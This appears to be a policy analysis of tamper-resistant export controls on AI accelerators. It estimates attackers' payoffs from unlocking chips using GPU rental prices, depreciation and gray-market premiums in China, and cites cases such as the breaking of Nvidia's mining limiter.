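Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none, to keep a shared flaw from defeating them all. An attacker might also find a way to run useful work through parts of the chip that no block controls, so Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control every path.

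Petrie budgets under 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would take up under 1 percent of an H100. Ansari objects that this budget "appears tight". Smart card makers have found that protecting against electrical disturbances, and against leaks through power use or timing, takes considerable space and design effort.

The objection has some force but probably isn't fatal. Even if each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5 percent of an H100. Protection against leaks matters less for a block with no secrets to leak, although some of Petrie's alternative blocks store secret keys. Detecting electrical disturbances would still be necessary. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has built the off-switch, so its size and resistance to attack are untested.

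### Stolen keys and pay-TV cards

A thief who steals the authority's key can sign licenses without touching a chip, so the attack destroys no sample chips and its cost doesn't grow with the number of chips. Tamper evidence doesn't help, because the chips are undamaged.

Something similar has happened to phones. Anderson relays Edward Snowden's report that the British intelligence agency GCHQ broke into the systems Gemalto used to load keys onto the SIM cards it made, and copied the keys to millions of them. Each card had its own key, so breaking into one card would not have exposed the others, but this gave no protection against someone copying the keys from the manufacturer.

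Petrie's main design avoids that theft because its chips have no secret keys to load. The authority's key could still be stolen. Petrie recommends keeping it in hardware security modules and requiring several independent parties to sign each license, so a thief would have to steal from more than one of them.

Recovering from a theft of private keys could be very difficult. Petrie wants the public key permanently wired into each block so that an attacker can't replace it, but this also prevents the authority from replacing it. If thieves obtained enough of the private keys to sign licenses, the affected chips would accept forged licenses for the rest of their working lives.

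By Anderson's account, pay-TV companies were in a better position, even though one break could let a pirate sell hundreds of thousands of copies. They put spare keys on legitimate cards. When pirate cards appeared, the companies broadcast a signal that switched the legitimate cards to the spare keys, and the pirates' customers lost their channels until someone repeated the attack. The companies could also mail out new cards fairly cheaply, whereas a $40,000 accelerator can't be replaced cheaply.

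By the late 1990s some pirates were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct the cards. More complex cards helped reduce the losses, but Anderson attributes much of the improvement to lawsuits and better coordination between legal and technical measures. Legal action depends on courts that will hear the case, so it would be of little use against a fleet of chips in a country whose government wants them unlocked.

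### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what buyers could do with its chips. In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners' computers made guesses, called hashes, and earned more the faster they guessed. That February, Nvidia introduced the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved its mining speed but left games unaffected.

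The limit cut the card's speed from 40–45 million hashes a second to 20–25 million, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. Removing it would therefore about double a miner's income before electricity costs. Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) would prevent its removal.

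The next month Nvidia accidentally released a driver that didn't enforce the limit, as Smith (2021) reported on March 16 in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* explained that owners only had to install the driver. Copies were soon available elsewhere online. Nobody had to defeat the handshake because the driver came from Nvidia, so the effect was much like that of a leaked signing key.

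Nvidia quickly withdrew the driver, and in May 2021 it extended the limit to more of its cards. This time outsiders had to develop the workaround. By August the mining program NBMiner could recover about 70 percent of full speed, according to *NiceHash officially cracks NVIDIA LHR limiter on Windows Linux platforms*. Another program used the remaining 30 percent to mine a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. Miners seeking a complete unlock also took risks. One supposed unlocking tool turned out to be malware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

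The mining company NiceHash announced on May 7, 2022, that it had fully unlocked Nvidia's mining limiter, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The speed of one high-end card, the RTX 3080 Ti, rose from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, though a few owners of other cards saw no improvement. NBMiner also achieved a full unlock within days. Two newer cards had a revised limiter, and NiceHash soon restored them to 90 percent of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

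The limit lasted about three months before a partial break and a year before a complete one. Both breaks were software that any owner could download, so unlocking a card cost practically nothing and nobody had to risk one in a laboratory. NiceHash could justify the development work because the unlock made its service more attractive to every miner with a card that had the limit.

The full unlock came too late to be worth much. Graphics card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR graphics card fully unlocked* described the mining craze as already "at its lowest". Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022, just over four months after NiceHash's announcement.

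A card bought in May 2021 and used to mine Ethereum until the switch to proof of stake would have run at half speed for three months, at 70 percent for nine and at full speed for the last four. Over those 16 months, the control would have reduced the card's output by about 26 percent, even though outsiders eventually defeated it completely at no cost to the card's owner.

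## How much is an unlocked accelerator-hour worth?

In early December 2026, published estimates of the rent for Nvidia's B200, one of its leading AI chips, ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. A B200 rented out constantly for a year would bring in $58,000 to $78,000. After idle time and running costs, its owner might keep $38,000 to $54,000. That is a reasonable first estimate of what a commercial attacker gains per year by unlocking a chip that stopped working when its license expired. The gain is smaller if the controls had left the chip partly usable, and larger for buyers who can't legally rent such chips at all.

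### How accelerator rental works

Cloud companies price accelerators by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. The rate depends on how firmly each side commits. An on-demand customer can start and stop at will. A customer who reserves chips for a year or more usually gets a lower hourly rate but pays even when the chips are idle. An interruptible (or "preemptible") rental also usually costs less than on-demand, because the provider can take the chip back at short notice. Cloud companies often call these rentals "spot", but publishers of price indexes also use that word for the going rate on short-term rentals in general.

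The discount for a long commitment varies a lot from chip to chip. The data company Ornn estimated in August and September 2026 that a one-year contract cost 2 percent less per hour than a one-month contract for the B200, 14 percent less for the older H100, 19 percent less for the B300 and 20 percent less for the H200. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) describes these numbers as analysts' estimates, not prices at which anyone could trade.

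An hour of unlocked compute is worth about what the market charges to rent an hour, provided the chips' holder has access to that market. If the chips stop working, a cloud company loses the rent its customers were paying, and an AI developer that uses its own chips has to rent replacements.

Rent is also becoming easier to observe. On December 1, 2026, the commodity price publisher Platts, part of S&P Global, began publishing daily US assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. According to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, Platts prices on-demand and interruptible service separately. It quotes each price per GPU-hour and per million tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), for 16 assessments in all. The exchange operator CME has planned futures contracts on H100 and B200 rents, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on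 5 October*.

### Prices in late 2026

Two sets of rental prices from late November cover most of the relevant chips. The index publisher Silicon Data lists the first on the page for its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. The second appeared a week later in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column multiplies each hourly price by the 8,760 hours in a year.

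| Chip | Silicon Data, about November 21 | EconoTimes, November 28 | A year of constant rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.10 | $2.95 | $26,000–27,000 |
| H200 | Not given | $6.88 | $60,000 |
| B200 | $6.94 | $9.52 | $61,000–83,000 |
| B300 | $7.59 | $10.85 | $66,000–95,000 |

The two sources' prices for the H100, which has been on the market for years, are within about 5 percent of each other. For the B200, the higher price is 37 percent above the lower.

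The EconoTimes figure for the H200 looks doubtful. It is more than twice the H100's and had risen almost 15 percent in a week. *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* (2026), from the price comparison site Unit Price Index, listed one H200 at $0.50 an hour on December 3 and marked that price as 86 percent below the median. That implies a median of about $3.57, roughly half the EconoTimes figure.

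### Why the indexes disagree

Rental price indexes differ in whether they track completed rentals or advertised rates. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was 29 percent higher, at $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cautions that the two are not directly comparable. The first gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers can presumably bargain. The second is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, so a tiny provider with high prices counts about as much as a big one. The price of completed rentals is the better guide to what an attacker could earn.

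Reported prices also depend on which providers and locations an index covers. Silicon Data publishes separate H100 indexes for neoclouds and for "hyperscalers", the giant general-purpose cloud companies, and the $2.74 figure covers neoclouds only. Platts assesses US prices, while SMM (2026), a Shanghai publisher of metals prices, began tracking rents in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia in September. EconoTimes calls its November figures "implied" prices without naming the index behind them, so we can't tell which of these differences explains its high B200 price.

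Even price indexes for the same chip can move differently. Ornn's B200 price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, while the research firm SemiAnalysis recorded only a mild increase, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Contract prices are steadier than spot prices. Between May and November, Silicon Data's B200 spot price rose 28 percent, but its price for 24-month contracts rose only 14 percent, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. An index that included more long contracts would have shown a smaller increase.

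Some large deals fall outside the indexes' range. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported on November 30 that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 an hour to about $11, still above every figure in the table. Sources also disagree about the direction of the market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, while 中财网 described spot rents on December 4 as stable.

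None of these numbers is the true price of a B200-hour. The range of $6.62 to $8.92 covers both Silicon Data's figure and Ornn's, and excludes the one B200 price whose origin is unclear.

### From gross rent to net yield

No provider rents out every chip for every hour. The best available figure for the share rented is for the A100, an older Nvidia chip. Ornn found that customers were renting 74 percent of the A100s listed by on-demand providers in March 2026 and 90 percent in September, averaging 80 percent over the period. Newer chips may be rented more of the time, but 80 percent is a reasonable starting estimate.

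The running costs in the next table are rough assumptions, not published figures. They are based on a B200 that draws 2 kilowatts around the clock, including its share of the server and cooling, and on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hosting, meaning data center space with power and cooling equipment, is assumed to cost $150 a month per kilowatt.

| Per B200 per year | At $6.62 an hour | At $8.92 an hour |
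|---|---|---|
| Rent at constant use | $58,000 | $78,100 |
| Idle 20 percent of the time | −$11,600 | −$15,600 |
| Electricity | −$1,800 | −$1,800 |
| Hosting | −$3,600 | −$3,600 |
| Networking, repairs and support | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Net yield | $38,000 | $54,100 |

Idle time costs more than everything else combined. Doubling all the running costs would still leave $30,000 to $46,000. The choice between the two rents changes the result by $16,000, so a more accurate price index would improve the estimate more than a more accurate electricity cost.

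A long contract would eliminate most of the idle time. By Ornn's estimates, a B200 owner could sign a one-year contract at a discount of about 2 percent and avoid the risk of idle time on the 20 percent of hours that might go unsold. An illicit operator would find this harder, because a customer who commits for a year has more reason to ask where the chips came from and whether they will remain available for the full term.

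The table leaves out the price of the chip because a holder who already owns a locked chip has paid for it whether or not the tampering goes ahead. Someone who buys locked chips to unlock them would have to subtract the purchase price. Similarly, if the holder can't get out of a lease on the building, they pay for hosting either way, and unlocking the chip is worth $3,600 more than the table shows.

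These yields are well below the $100,000 of unlocked value in the earlier example, which a B200 would take roughly two to two and a half years to earn at steady rents. If the attacker counts only the first year and the other values stay the same, the break-even fleet rises from 239 chips to 710 at the lower rent or 470 at the higher one. The per-chip cost that makes tampering unprofitable at any scale falls from $86,000 to about $30,000 or $45,000, respectively.

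Replacing a ruined B200 might also cost more than the example's $40,000. According to 中财网, a cloud company needs about nine months to recover the cost of a B200. Renting one out constantly for nine months at Ornn's price would bring in $59,000. If a chip costs that much, and one attempt in ten destroys a chip, the average attempt costs $1,900 more than the example assumed, which is small compared with the uncertainty in rents.

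The same control would be a much stronger deterrent on a cheaper chip. Under similar assumptions and with a power draw of 1.4 kilowatts, an H100 rented at $3 an hour would net only about $14,000 a year. A per-chip cost of around $9,000 would make the first year's rent not worthwhile.

### When rent overstates the gain

If the control only slows the chip or limits how it can connect to others, the holder can already rent it out, and tampering adds only the difference in rent. Suppose a locked B200 earns half the normal rent. At the lower price and 80 percent occupancy, it brings in $23,200 a year locked and $46,400 unlocked. Electricity and hosting cost the same in both cases, so the gain from tampering is $23,200 a year. Faking a location report may bring in no extra rent and only protect the holder from whatever would happen if the authorities knew where the chip was.

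The second problem is that an illicit operator may not be able to charge the market rate. Customers already distinguish between lawful providers. SemiAnalysis counted 323 GPU cloud companies in September 2026, tested or reviewed 77 of them, and gave medal ratings to only 19. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reports that Nebius, one of the two top-rated companies, consistently charges more than its competitors. An operator of tampered chips would struggle to pass a customer's security review and probably couldn't send a faulty chip back to Nvidia.

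A discount reduces the operator's net yield by a larger percentage than it reduces the rent, because running costs stay the same. Renting at 30 percent below the $6.62 price would cut the net yield from $38,000 to $24,000, and renting at half price would cut it to about $15,000, a loss of roughly 60 percent. Listings can go as low as the $0.50 H200 on RunPod's "Community Cloud", one of the cheaper tiers of the market, but a single listing that far from the median is not evidence of a typical discount.

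The size of the discount would depend on how badly customers want chips. In September, Nanos and colleagues wrote that "GPU supply has gone to zero", and few customers can be choosy in a market like that. If the surplus The Information describes lasts, customers can go elsewhere.

An operator could also avoid the question by selling a model's output instead of the chip's time. Anyone may run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and customers who send it requests over the internet never see the hardware. Ornn calculated that, at September 1 rents, producing a million tokens with one such model on a B200 cost $0.47 in its base case and $0.15 with the chip fully busy. An operator who sold the tokens for more than this would earn more than the rent, before other expenses. But the operator would have many competitors. Ornn cites counts of 18 to 22 providers for several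 popular open models, with the most expensive charging 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Token prices can also fall quickly. Silicon Data's market-wide index of what customers pay dropped from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in the week to November 21.

A holder who wants the compute for its own work has no customers to reassure. The market rent remains a fair measure of its gain, because the holder would otherwise have to pay that rent.

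### When rent understates the gain

That reasoning fails for a buyer who can't rent legally at any price. Market rent is roughly what an hour is worth to the least eager customer who still pays it. Others would pay more if they had to, but the market charges everyone about the same. A buyer shut out of the market can't get that rate, so an hour may be worth more to them than the market rent. If a developer would pay $20 an hour rather than go without, a year of constant use is worth about $175,000 to them, more than twice the highest estimate for an ordinary B200 owner.

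Chinese developers are the obvious example. Until recently, many could rent Nvidia chips in neighboring countries, and SMM's announcement calls Southeast Asia the "first stop" for Chinese companies expanding abroad. While they could, rents in Singapore or Malaysia limited what a Chinese company would gain by unlocking a chip at home. Parekh describes new US curbs on remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which would remove that limit for companies that obey them. Going without the chips can set a developer back by months. EconoTimes reported in late November that US limits on advanced computing could delay GLM-5.5, a model that the Chinese developer Z.AI had planned for that month, until 2027.

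The curbs could also lower rents in the United States, since Parekh expects them to free up chips and data center space for American developers in the short term. If rents fell while unlocked chips became more valuable to the buyers the curbs exclude, anyone using the US rent to judge how much tamper resistance a chip needs would wrongly conclude that it needed less.

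## How fast does the payoff from a slow attack shrink?

If an attack takes two years and the chip has a five-year earning life, the attacker loses 40 percent of the chip's total rent if rents hold steady, and 58 percent if they fall by about a quarter each year. Until late 2025, most market observers expected rents to fall steeply. In 2026 they rose instead, even though newer chips did far more work per dollar. Delaying an attacker still helps a defender, but the chips may still be valuable when the attack succeeds.

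### Three meanings of depreciation

Accounting depreciation is a schedule in the owner's books, and changing it doesn't change the chip. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip expected to last four years, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. If the company decides the chip will last eight years, the yearly expense halves and profits go up.

Market depreciation is the fall in a chip's rental or sale price. Obsolescence is the fall in the cost of doing the same work on newer hardware.

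An attacker who rents out unlocked chips earns the market rent, so the calculation should use market depreciation. The accounting life is still useful as a company's forecast of how long it will use its chips. Obsolescence suggests how rents would change if newer chips were plentiful.

### The rent left after a delay

Suppose rent falls at a continuous rate d, so that after s years a chip earns e^(−ds) times its initial rent. If the chip's earning life is T years and the attack takes t years, the attacker collects rent only between t and T. That adds up to

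(e^(−dt) − e^(−dT)) / d

years' worth of the initial rent. If rents are flat, it is simply T − t.

If a chip has a five-year life and the attack takes two years, an attacker facing flat rents keeps three years of rent out of five, or 60 percent. If rents fall 26 percent a year (d = 0.3), the full five years are worth 2.59 years of initial rent, of which 1.09, or 42 percent, remain after the attack. The next table gives the share left after a two-year attack for other chip lives and rates of decline.

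| Earning life | Rents rise (d = −0.1) | Rents flat | Rents fall (d = 0.3) | Rents fall faster (d = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37% | 33% | 24% | 21% |
| 5 years | 66% | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| 8 years | 82% | 75% | 50% | 43% |

The formula ignores interest. If the attacker could earn 10 percent a year on the money elsewhere, d should be about 0.1 higher, which lowers the five-year share with flat rents from 60 to 54 percent.

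When rents fall, running costs increase the share of the payoff lost to delay, because electricity and hosting don't get cheaper too. At the lower of the two B200 rents used earlier, a chip brings in $46,400 a year, allowing for idle time, and costs $8,400 a year to run. If rents fall at d = 0.3, it nets $78,000 over five years, of which only $25,000 comes after the two-year attack. If rents stay flat, it nets $190,000, of which $114,000 comes after the attack.

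With the other values from the worked example, the attacker needs 1,202 chips to break even if rents fall and 208 if they stay flat. Tampering would be unprofitable at any scale if it cost about $19,000 per chip with falling rents, or about $99,000 per chip with flat rents.

These figures assume that the whole fleet is unlocked at once, but a laboratory attack would unlock chips gradually. Suppose that after two years of development, three machines start on a fleet of 10,000 chips, each handling about 1,100 a year. The last chips would be unlocked just as their five years ran out. The average chip would yield 30 percent of its total rent if rents were flat, and 18 percent at d = 0.3.

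### How quickly newer chips improve

*Chip performance per dollar*, from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. If rents for old chips fell at the same pace, d would be about 0.4, and a two-year attack would leave the attacker with 36 percent of five years' rent. That share would be 41 percent at the low end of the interval and 31 percent at the high end.

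Performance per dollar improved unevenly, growing only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. An attacker working through the slower period would have lost little to obsolescence. The estimate uses peak performance from specification sheets and mostly one price per chip. The series stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include later price changes.

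Some published rates of progress are much faster, but they include more than improvements in chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Much of that fall probably comes from more efficient models and software, which can also run on old chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture* reports that Blackwell chips produce 30 times as many tokens per second on leading workloads as the previous generation, Hopper, did a year earlier, but that comparison also includes a year of software work. Using either number in the formula would make almost any slow attack look hopeless.

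### Rents fell, then rose

*H100 prices are melting UP*, an article in the newsletter Latent Space, reports that H100 rents have risen sharply since December 2025. Rents were falling in 2024, which gave good reason at the time to think that slow attacks were self-defeating. In October 2024, Latent Space described rents falling faster than in earlier chip cycles and suggested that a small bubble had burst. The newer article stands by that account of the period.

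SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38 percent, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Suppose someone had started breaking a locked H100 in October, when the chip could earn income for another four years, and finished in March. The remaining 43 months at the March price would bring in 24 percent more than all 48 months at the October price.

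SemiAnalysis also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. For those chips, d was about zero over a period at least as long as the attack in the example.

Other evidence also shows prices rising, though not always by the same amount. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese industry sources who put the rise in H100 rents there at 20 to 30 percent since October 2025. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices in October 2026 by 17 percent for the H100 and by about 19 to 21 percent for the H200, B200 and B300.

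Demand for the A100, which came out in 2020, also strengthened, and far fewer sat idle by September. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price on China's black market. The crackdown makes that increase a poor guide to prices elsewhere.

Old chips can become obsolete and more expensive at the same time because rent depends on what else a customer can get. When newer chips are plentiful, nobody will pay much more for a unit of work on an H100 than it costs on a B300, but that limit disappears once the newer chips are all taken. By March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Rising memory prices had also pushed up the cost of servers, which led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters. For some training jobs,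 the H100 was still the best value.

Rents may not keep rising for five years. The forecasts of 2025 were wrong within months, and today's could be too. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rental deals, so it benefits from a busy market, and the surplus that The Information describes could be the start of another fall. In the last week of November, the B300's rent dropped 5.7 percent while rents for the three older chips rose, according to EconoTimes. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin, so prices at any one moment can be misleadingly high or low.

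### How many earning years a chip has

The earning life, T, is also disputed, mostly because of an argument over company accounts. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. They generally spread the cost of a GPU over five or six years, while he expects chips to be obsolete in two or three, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. If chips do become obsolete in three years, an attack that takes two years leaves at most about a third of the rent, unless rents rise.

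Companies have changed their depreciation periods before. Amazon went from three years to four in 2020, and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* says the three biggest cloud companies later settled on six. Amazon has since shortened its period again. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*.

DSHR's Blog (2025) compares AI chips with Bitcoin mining rigs, which miners wrote off over five years although their economic life was about 16 months. If AI chips had an equally short economic life, an attack that took two years would yield nothing. But an old AI chip can move to less demanding work, while a mining rig can do only one job and becomes unprofitable once rivals have more power-efficient machines.

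Wear does not limit how long a GPU pays off. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a research cluster that replaced only 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year. Google's cloud retired Nvidia's P100 nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, though the chips still worked. Many of the retired cards were probably younger than that, because these ages count from the model's launch. Zeoli also argues that a GPU earns most of its money early, which is what a positive d means.

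Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a chip's earning life ends when its rent no longer covers its power and cooling. T therefore depends on d. The B200 in the example initially rents for 5.5 times its running costs. Its rent falls to the level of those costs after 5.7 years at d = 0.3 and after 4.3 years at d = 0.4. If rents halved every year, this would take only two and a half years, and a two-year attack would leave six months of thin profits. If rents stayed flat, the chip would remain profitable until it failed or lost software support.

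Cooper is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable (*Hyperscaler depreciation*, 2026), and the 2026 market supports that view so far. Five years is a fair working assumption for a chip's useful life, and three looks too short while customers are still competing for H100s.

### When the clock starts

In the formula, t is the time during which the control keeps the chip from earning. This can be much shorter than the time the attacker spends on research. A cloud company with two years left on its licenses can spend both years developing an attack without losing any rent. A holder who only wants to fake a location report also keeps earning while developing the attack.

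Someone who plans to buy locked chips can experiment on a few samples and wait until the attack works before paying for the rest. If rents have fallen by then, the chips should be cheaper too. Delay hurts someone who already owns a building full of locked chips the most.

Uncertainty about rents also favors the attacker, who can abandon the attack if rents collapse and continue if they rise. A chip's designers have to choose its physical protection years in advance and can't strengthen it in chips they have already sold.

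Delay hurts an attacker more if it wants to keep up with the leading AI developers. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a locked cluster just large enough for a leading training run when the attack began would supply one twenty-fifth of the computation needed for such a run two years later, even if its rental value hadn't changed. A state with a deadline may also care more about the delay than about the lost rental value.

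### Closing the window early

A defender who can repair a break can limit the attacker's payoff without waiting for the chips to lose value. Suppose the attack takes two years and a repair takes effect one year later. The attacker then gets 20 percent of five years' rent if rents are flat or rise at 10 percent a year, and 18 percent at d = 0.3. Because the share changes so little, prompt repair protects the defender from a bad forecast of rents. This is a large advantage given how bad the forecasts have been.

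Short licenses can limit the damage from some attacks. If someone tricks the authority into issuing a license for a B200, a one-month license is worth about $3,200 to the holder and a one-year license about $38,000. Each renewal also gives the authority a chance to demand proof that the chip is running repaired firmware. But a chip whose license check no longer works will keep running after its license expires.

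Revoking a key means that everyone who relies on it stops accepting it. If an attacker extracts the key that a chip uses to sign its location reports, the landmark servers can then reject that key. The chip will still compute, so revocation would hurt a cloud company whose auditors expect valid reports, but not a smuggler who has stopped sending any. The authority also cannot revoke a licensing key that is permanently wired into the chips, as in Petrie's off-switch.

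Replacing the vulnerable chips would work against all of these attackers if they no longer had the old ones, but normal turnover is slow. Nvidia ended support for its Volta chips in CUDA, its main programming software, eight years after their launch, according to Zeoli. A shortage slows turnover further. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts for four more years, and argues that higher rents lengthen a chip's economic life. So high rents both make a break more valuable and keep the vulnerable chips in service longer.

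### The next generation

An attack may also remain useful after the chips it first worked on have aged. If the next generation uses much of the same firmware or the same security processor, most of the research is already done. If adapting the attack takes six months, the attacker keeps 90 percent of five years' rent on the new chips if rents are flat and 82 percent at d = 0.3, compared with 60 and 42 percent on the old ones. NiceHash had a similar head start when Nvidia revised its mining limiter, and it soon recovered most of the lost speed.

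Physical attacks probably carry over less well to a new chip, because the layout changes and the attacker has to find the security circuits again. A chipmaker could make software attacks harder to carry over by redesigning the security firmware for each generation. But new code introduces new flaws, while the old code has had years of testing.

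## What do gray-market prices for AI chips show?

In late November 2026, sellers in China quoted the Washington Post $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The same server costs an estimated $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. The difference, called the gray-market premium, is at least $300,000 per chip, up from about $9,000 a year earlier. The premium is the most direct evidence of what AI chips are worth to buyers blocked by export controls. But the chips smuggled today have no lock to defeat, so the premium measures the value of tampering only under certain conditions.

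### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The earliest prices are for the A100. In June 2023 two vendors in Shenzhen told Reuters they could supply small numbers of the chips for $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to TechSpot's *US sanctions ignite booming black market*. Pan and Deng, in *Tech war*, found another vendor asking $17,709.

Prices from the next two years come mostly from individual deals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken to China, lists two deals with both a maker's price and a resale price. In one, about 2,000 chips with a maker's price of $50 million resold for $103 million. In the other, 4,800 chips with a maker's price of $180 million resold for $230 million.

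*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) describes the B200 as the most popular and most widely available smuggled chip by mid-2025. *媒體：英偉達高端AI芯片在華黑市價格翻倍* (Sputnik, 2026) gives a price of 3 million to 3.5 million yuan for a rack of eight B200s, a premium of about 50 percent. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, published that figure in June 2026, but it probably dates from 2025 because the accompanying details match Wu and Olcott's investigation for the Financial Times.

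B300 prices come closest to a like-for-like series. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story from April 2026, reports that the price of an eight-chip server rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April. Traders told the Financial Times that the price had passed 8 million yuan by June, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

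The biggest price jump came in the autumn. On November 9, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a price of $2.8 million. The quotes of up to $3.4 million appeared about two weeks later in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) and *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

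The table converts yuan at 7 to the dollar. Its row for early November uses the US price estimate from later that month.

| Date | Hardware | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Premium | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One A100 | $17,709–20,000 | $10,000 | 77–100% | $8,000–10,000 |
| 2024 or 2025 | About 2,000 chips | $103 million | $50 million | 106% | $27,000 |
| 2024 or 2025 | 4,800 chips | $230 million | $180 million | 28% | $10,000 |
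| Mid-2025 | Eight B200s | $430,000–500,000 | Not given | About 50% | $18,000–21,000 |
| Late 2025 | Eight B300s | $570,000 | $500,000 | 14% | $9,000 |
| April 2026 | Eight B300s | $1 million | $550,000 | 82% | $56,000 |
| June 2026 | Eight B300s | $1.1 million | $400,000–550,000 | 100–175% | $69,000–88,000 |
| Early November 2026 | Eight B300s | $2.8 million | $500,000–600,000 | 370–460% | $275,000–288,000 |
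| Late November 2026 | Eight B300s | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 400–580% | $300,000–363,000 |

The June range is wide because the Financial Times put the US price at about $400,000, while Reuters had reported $550,000 two months earlier. At the lower US price, the premium in late 2025 would have been 43 percent instead of 14 percent. By November the Chinese price was so high that this disagreement hardly mattered.

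Older and weaker hardware also became more expensive. James reports that the price of A100 servers rose from 200,000 to 600,000 yuan. If each holds eight chips, a five-year-old A100 in China cost about $11,000 in June 2026, slightly more than a new one cost elsewhere in 2023. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June, according to OODA Loop. In December, 唐's *黃仁勳風暴封鎖線被破？* cited a Financial Times report that the price of the RTX 5090, a gaming card, had risen 150 percent to 50,000 yuan.

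Restricted chips have sometimes been cheaper in China. In 2024 Chinese data centers charged $6 an hour to rent a server with eight A100s, less than US customers paid, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

One of the few recorded sale prices also shows little sign of a premium. In May and June 2025, the Chinese firm Sharetronic sold about 300 servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Most of the servers held H100s or H200s. At eight chips per server, the price was about $38,000 a chip, almost exactly the maker's price in Epoch AI's 4,800-chip deal. The tax invoices for this sale are better evidence than a trader's quote, but a company can charge its own subsidiary any price it chooses.

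### Why the premium rose

Tougher enforcement explains some of the premium's sharp rise in 2026. US export controls were already more than three years old by then, so their existence alone can't explain it. Traders said supplies had dwindled after US authorities stepped up their investigations in late 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Taiwan and Malaysia, two common transit points, reportedly tightened their checks too. Reuters' sources also cited the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March.

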